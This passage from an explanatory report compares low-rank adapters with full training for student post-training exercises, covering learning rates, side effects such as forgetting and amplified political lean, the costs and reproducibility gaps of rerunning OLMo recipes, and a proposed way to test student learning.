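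The evidence from reinforcement learning is similar, but there is less of it. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, describes a study in which PPO with adapters matched or slightly beat full training of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. *SRPO* (2026) reports that rank-128 adapters reached 97.8% of full training's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems. Full training scored 73.3%, so the gap is about 1.6 points, or about half a problem on the 30-problem test. However, *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) argues that some parts of the network need full training for RLVR.

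Adapters also need different settings from full training. Schulman and colleagues found that the best learning rate for adapters was about 10 times the rate for full training, while *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* puts the typical ratio at about 33. A student who copied Tülu 3's SFT rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ into an adapter run could therefore set the rate far too low and blame the adapter for the result. Adapters should also cover all the layers, because those on the attention layers alone did worse, even with as many trainable parameters. In some tests, large batches hurt adapters more than full training.

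The greater concern for a course is that adapters may hide side effects. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2025) found that models trained with adapters forget less than fully trained ones, which is good unless the exercise is meant to measure forgetting. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used both adapters and full training on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with data that leaned towards one political party. Both methods amplified the lean, but full training amplified it more on average. Adapters are therefore a reasonable choice for comparing scores, but a small side effect in an adapter run may be larger in full training. Students can check by running both methods on models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer.

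### Rerunning an open recipe

Academic groups have rerun whole open recipes on hardware that is modest for a laboratory but not for a student. Researchers at KTH in Stockholm repeated the post-training of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 for *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, using eight A100s for SFT and DPO and 16 for reinforcement learning. At the speeds assumed above, DPO on all 371,767 pairs would cost about $190, most of the larger allowance. The two reinforcement-learning stages together need about 4 million responses, and generating these alone would cost around $800 at 400 tokens each.

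*WildTrace* used 32 A100s to post-train the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 2.15 million SFT examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 170,000 prompts. At Modal's prices, $250 would rent that many GPUs for just under three hours. Students are better off starting from a public checkpoint and running one stage on part of the data.

The KTH researchers also had to fill gaps in the OLMo 2 release. Ai2 hasn't published the checkpoint from which it started its logged SFT run. The code version the researchers used lacked a DPO configuration file, so they copied one from another version. One required software package was no longer available, so they installed the next release.

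Published settings can also differ from what the code does. In the last phase of OLMo 2's pretraining, the configuration file gives one term in the loss a weight of 10⁻⁵, but the training program uses 10⁻⁴ regardless. For SFT, Ai2 summed the loss over tokens, while the KTH researchers kept their code's default, which averages it. This is the choice behind the gradient-accumulation bug described earlier. The difference didn't invalidate their comparison, since they trained both models the same way, but their SFT was not an exact copy of Ai2's.

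An instructor could turn this into an exercise that needs no GPU by giving students an open recipe and asking them to list every setting they would have to guess. CSE 5525 already requires students to submit their code, random seeds and a description of their software, and the staff rerun some of the experiments.

### Would students understand more?

The argument for these exercises comes from experiments on models, not measurements of what students learn, so it rests on instructors' judgement. CSE 5525 is meant to teach students where alignment helps, where it hurts and why, and they are graded on their experimental design and analysis. But a good grade can't show whether a student would have learned less from a different assignment.

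A course could test this at little cost. Half the students, chosen at random, would do the label-reversal exercise before a short quiz, and the other half would do it afterward. In the quiz, students would look at results from unfamiliar training runs and say which differences are probably real and what else could explain them. With 30 students in each half, the comparison could reliably detect only a large benefit, of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so several courses might have to pool their results.
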